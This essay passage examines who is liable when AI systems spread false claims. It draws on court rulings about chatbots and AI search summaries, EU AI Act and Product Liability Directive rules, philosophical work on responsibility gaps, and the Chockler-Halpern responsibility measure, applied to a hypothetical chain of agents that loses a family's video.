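A Hamburg court had issued a similar order in September 2025, after an AI Overview invented customer complaints about a company and Google ignored a request to remove them. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the Hamburg judges also attributed the overview to Google, but held that Google isn't liable for every error and must act once someone specifically proves a statement false. The two courts may differ less than they seem to, because the Munich judges considered a duty to check that begins only with a warning.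 Google had received two warnings, so this didn't affect the outcome.

| Case | Who published | Who was warned | Who relied | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada, on its website | Nobody, though a link led to the correct rule | Moffatt | C$650.88 | Moffatt won in February 2024 |
| Walters | OpenAI, to one journalist | The journalist | Nobody | None proved | Dismissed in May 2025 |
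| Wolf River | Google, to anyone searching | Google, according to the company | Customers, according to the company | Up to $210 million claimed | Undecided as of January 2026 |
| Munich | Google, to anyone searching | Google, twice | No proof needed | Damage to reputation | Order in May 2026, Google plans to appeal |

OpenAI benefited from having warned readers, but Google had itself been warned, which counted against it. Warnings to readers may not last in a shared store. If agent A summarizes a chatbot's answer, it will probably leave out the disclaimer underneath, much as scientists dropped the words "up to" from the irrigation figures. Agents B and C would then rely on the claim without any warning.

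### What European law makes companies record

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can detect risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

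These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, they would do little for the people in the cases above. An airline's chatbot or a search summary isn't normally high-risk. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 requires a log of events without specifying that it must record which stored claim an answer relied on. Six months is also short for a lawsuit, since Moffatt's case took fifteen months from the first refund request to the decision. The Munich judges considered whether the AI Act could help the publisher and found that it offered only a complaint to a regulator. (The marking duties in Article 50 don't provide compensation either.)

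The revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A person whose claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In very complex cases, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows they are likely.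 The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A missing log, which would previously have helped the company, may therefore now help the claimant.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Harm from a false claim | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Yes |
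| Loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work | Yes |
| Loss of business data | No |
| Purely financial loss, such as the price of an airline ticket | No |
| Damage to a person's or company's reputation | No |

The recitals of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which explain how to interpret it, state that information isn't a product. Under the directive, a person can therefore bring a claim over a faulty program that damages a computer, but not over a false statement in an e-book. It isn't clear how courts will treat a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer, because the answer is information but the program that produced it is a product.

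The AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the remaining harms. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue under national rules that require fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

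National law still fills some gaps. A customer can sue a company under their contract and, where the law allows, for misrepresentation. A person can also sue to defend their reputation. A business that loses money because it read a false claim in a stranger's store has a much harder case, since many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss between parties without a contract. The public may be in the weakest position. If thousands of people come to believe a false figure about crop irrigation, each may lose nothing that a court can measure, so nobody has a claim to bring.

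### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Moral blame and legal liability are hard to assign when many people contribute to a result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it.

Thompson proposed judging each official by what they had contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excused them. He thought blaming the person at the top was unfair if that person couldn't have known about the mistake or prevented it, and that blaming the whole organisation treated an official who objected like one who pushed the decision through. Provenance records make his approach easier to apply because they separate the contributions, but judging an excuse is harder because it requires knowing what each company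 should have checked.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed if neither had enough control.

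Several philosophers dispute the claim that automated systems create a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for what a system does. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that these systems usually act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can change or stop them. He held that those people remain responsible. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, partly because holding someone responsible can mean asking them to explain what happened or put it right, as well as blaming them.

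Matthias is right that a company can't foresee each error, but it can often foresee that some will happen. Google couldn't have predicted that its model would confuse this publisher with a scam. But a company that says the overwhelming majority of its answers are accurate evidently expects some to be wrong, so it is reasonable to ask it to prepare for complaints. The argument for a gap is more convincing when a small company has no reason to doubt a well-sourced entry that its agent reads in someone else's store.

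The law can also make a company pay for harm without finding it at fault, as product liability does. The victim then gets compensation, but the moral question of whether the company did anything wrong may remain.

### Measuring a share of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in 2004. Their measure depends on how close one party came to being able to change the result alone:

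$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Here *k* is the fewest other changes needed before this party's change would alter the result. Responsibility is 1 for a party that could have changed the result alone (*k* = 0), and 0 for a party that could not have affected it whatever the others did.

Suppose eleven reviewers vote on A's claim that the storage service accepts files of up to 500 MB, and a simple majority decides. If they accept it by six votes to five, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so each of them bears a responsibility of 1. If all eleven accept it, five others would have to switch before any one reviewer's switch could reverse the result, so each reviewer bears a responsibility of 1/6.

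| Votes for the false claim | Other votes that must change first | Responsibility of each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 of 11 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8 of 11 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 9 of 11 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 10 of 11 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 11 of 11 | 5 | 1/6 |

These numbers add up to 6 in the closest vote and about 1.8 in the unanimous one, so they can't be used directly as shares of the damages. A court dividing the damages in proportion to them would charge each of the six supporters a sixth in the first case, and each of the eleven an eleventh in the second.

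The measure explains why a unanimous mistake feels like nobody's fault. Each reviewer can truthfully say that a single objection would have changed nothing, and in a unanimous panel of 101, each would bear a responsibility of only 1/51. This creates a bad incentive among AI reviewers, which are often wrong together, because a reviewer that expects the others to approve has little reason to test the claim.

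The dilution disappears if the calculation includes the cause that the reviewers share. Suppose all eleven run on one model that misread the help page, and another model would have read it correctly. Changing the model would then have reversed every vote, so the company that chose it bears a responsibility of 1. If the reviewers instead read the page correctly but the page was wrong, the storage service bears a responsibility of 1. An investigator who looks only at the votes would miss both causes.

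A reviewer who tested the claim as well as anyone could has the same degree of responsibility as one who approved it without reading it, so a high degree doesn't mean that someone behaved badly. To capture this difference, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. If a reviewer thought there was a 10% chance that the limit was wrong, and expected its own vote to be decisive, its blame would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The calculation can also use what the reviewer should have believed, so ignorance isn't always an excuse.

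### One false limit and three companies

Suppose agents A, B and C belong to three companies that use the same store. A's company publishes notes on online services, and A copies the 500 MB upload limit from the storage service's mistaken help page. B's company sells backup software. B reads the note and writes a script that uploads each file in one piece and then deletes the original. C's company looks after people's photos and videos, and C runs the script on a family's 300 MB wedding video. The storage service rejects the upload because its real limit is 50 MB. The script deletes the original anyway, so the family loses the video.

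The family would probably start with C's company, which it paid to look after the video. After *Moffatt*, the company would be unwise to argue that its agent acted alone. The family could also sue B's company under the Product Liability Directive, because the script is commercial software and the video is private data. The family's best argument would be that a backup program that deletes the original without checking the upload is defective, whatever the file limit is. The directive wouldn't apply if the video belonged to a professional wedding photographer.

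A's company would be harder to sue. Its note is information, and it had no contract with the family. The storage service is in a similar position, even though the false claim began with its typo. The family might have a better case if they had complained to either about the 500 MB figure before the loss, but they had never seen it.

Each company has only part of the evidence. C's log shows that it ran the script, B's shows that it read A's note, and A's shows that it opened the help page. The AI Act doesn't require any of them to keep these logs, because backing up videos isn't a high-risk use. A court could order B's company to disclose its log under the directive, but no company is legally required to keep a record of the whole chain.

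In this chain, one test upload by any of the three agents would have saved the video, so each company bears a responsibility of 1. The result would be different if the three agents had each posted the limit separately and the family's own software had read the posts:

| When the family's software accepts the limit | Responsibility of each company |
|---|---|
| Only if all three give it | 1 |
| If at least two give it | 1/2 |
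| If any one gives it | 1/3 |

More copies of a claim thus reduce each company's responsibility, although every copy makes the claim look better supported.

The measure of blame has another weakness here. If A expects B to test the limit, B expects C to, and C assumes that B already has, each can conclude that its own mistake is unlikely to matter. Judged by their own beliefs, all three have a degree of blame close to zero. A court could avoid this by asking what each company should have expected, given that nobody had agreed to test anything.

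### Who should pay

Under strict deployer liability, C's company would have to compensate the family even if it had been careful. The family would know whom to sue and wouldn't need to reconstruct what happened in three companies' systems. C's company chose to let an agent handle the video, and it could have tested the script on a spare file. It could also recover some of the money from its suppliers by contract. The main objection is that the company would often pay for mistakes it could not realistically have found. A small company has little power to negotiate with a large supplier, which may exclude all liability in its terms. The supplier then has less reason to prevent mistakes.

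Shared liability gives every company in the chain a reason to check. Suppose a specialist recovers the video for €6,000 and a court divides the cost equally among the three companies. Each owes €2,000, but if A's company has gone bankrupt, the family gets only €4,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole €6,000 from either of the others, which then have to settle the split between themselves. The Product Liability Directive uses this rule when several companies are liable for the same damage. Deciding the shares is difficult because automated methods still often attribute the error to the wrong step, and an expert investigation could easily cost more than a small claim is worth.

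For consumer claims, strict liability for the deployer seems the better starting point, and the deployer should be free to recover from others later. Moffatt would probably not have pursued three software companies over C$650. The case for strict liability is weaker between businesses, because they can test each other's data and agree in advance on who bears the risk.

A third possibility is to require whoever runs the store to keep derivation links, investigate specific complaints and notify everyone who has read a claim that turns out to be false. Only the operator can see all the readers, so it could notify both B and C after one complaint about the 500 MB limit. The Hamburg court's approach to Google would be a sensible model, because it doesn't expect the operator to know that every entry is true. However, a duty that begins with a complaint comes too late for the first victim. It also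 gives the operator a reason to remove true claims when a powerful company objects, since removing a claim takes less work than investigating it. Requiring the operator to mark the claim as disputed while it investigates would reduce that problem.

Insurance can pay the family quickly even if nobody establishes which agent caused the loss. An insurer can also demand logs or test uploads before it covers a company, and it may check more often than a regulator would. This works best when companies make mistakes independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing €1 million, and if the companies' mistakes are independent, it will face more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. If the companies all rely on the same model or store and fail together, the expected cost is still €1 million a year,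 but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other.
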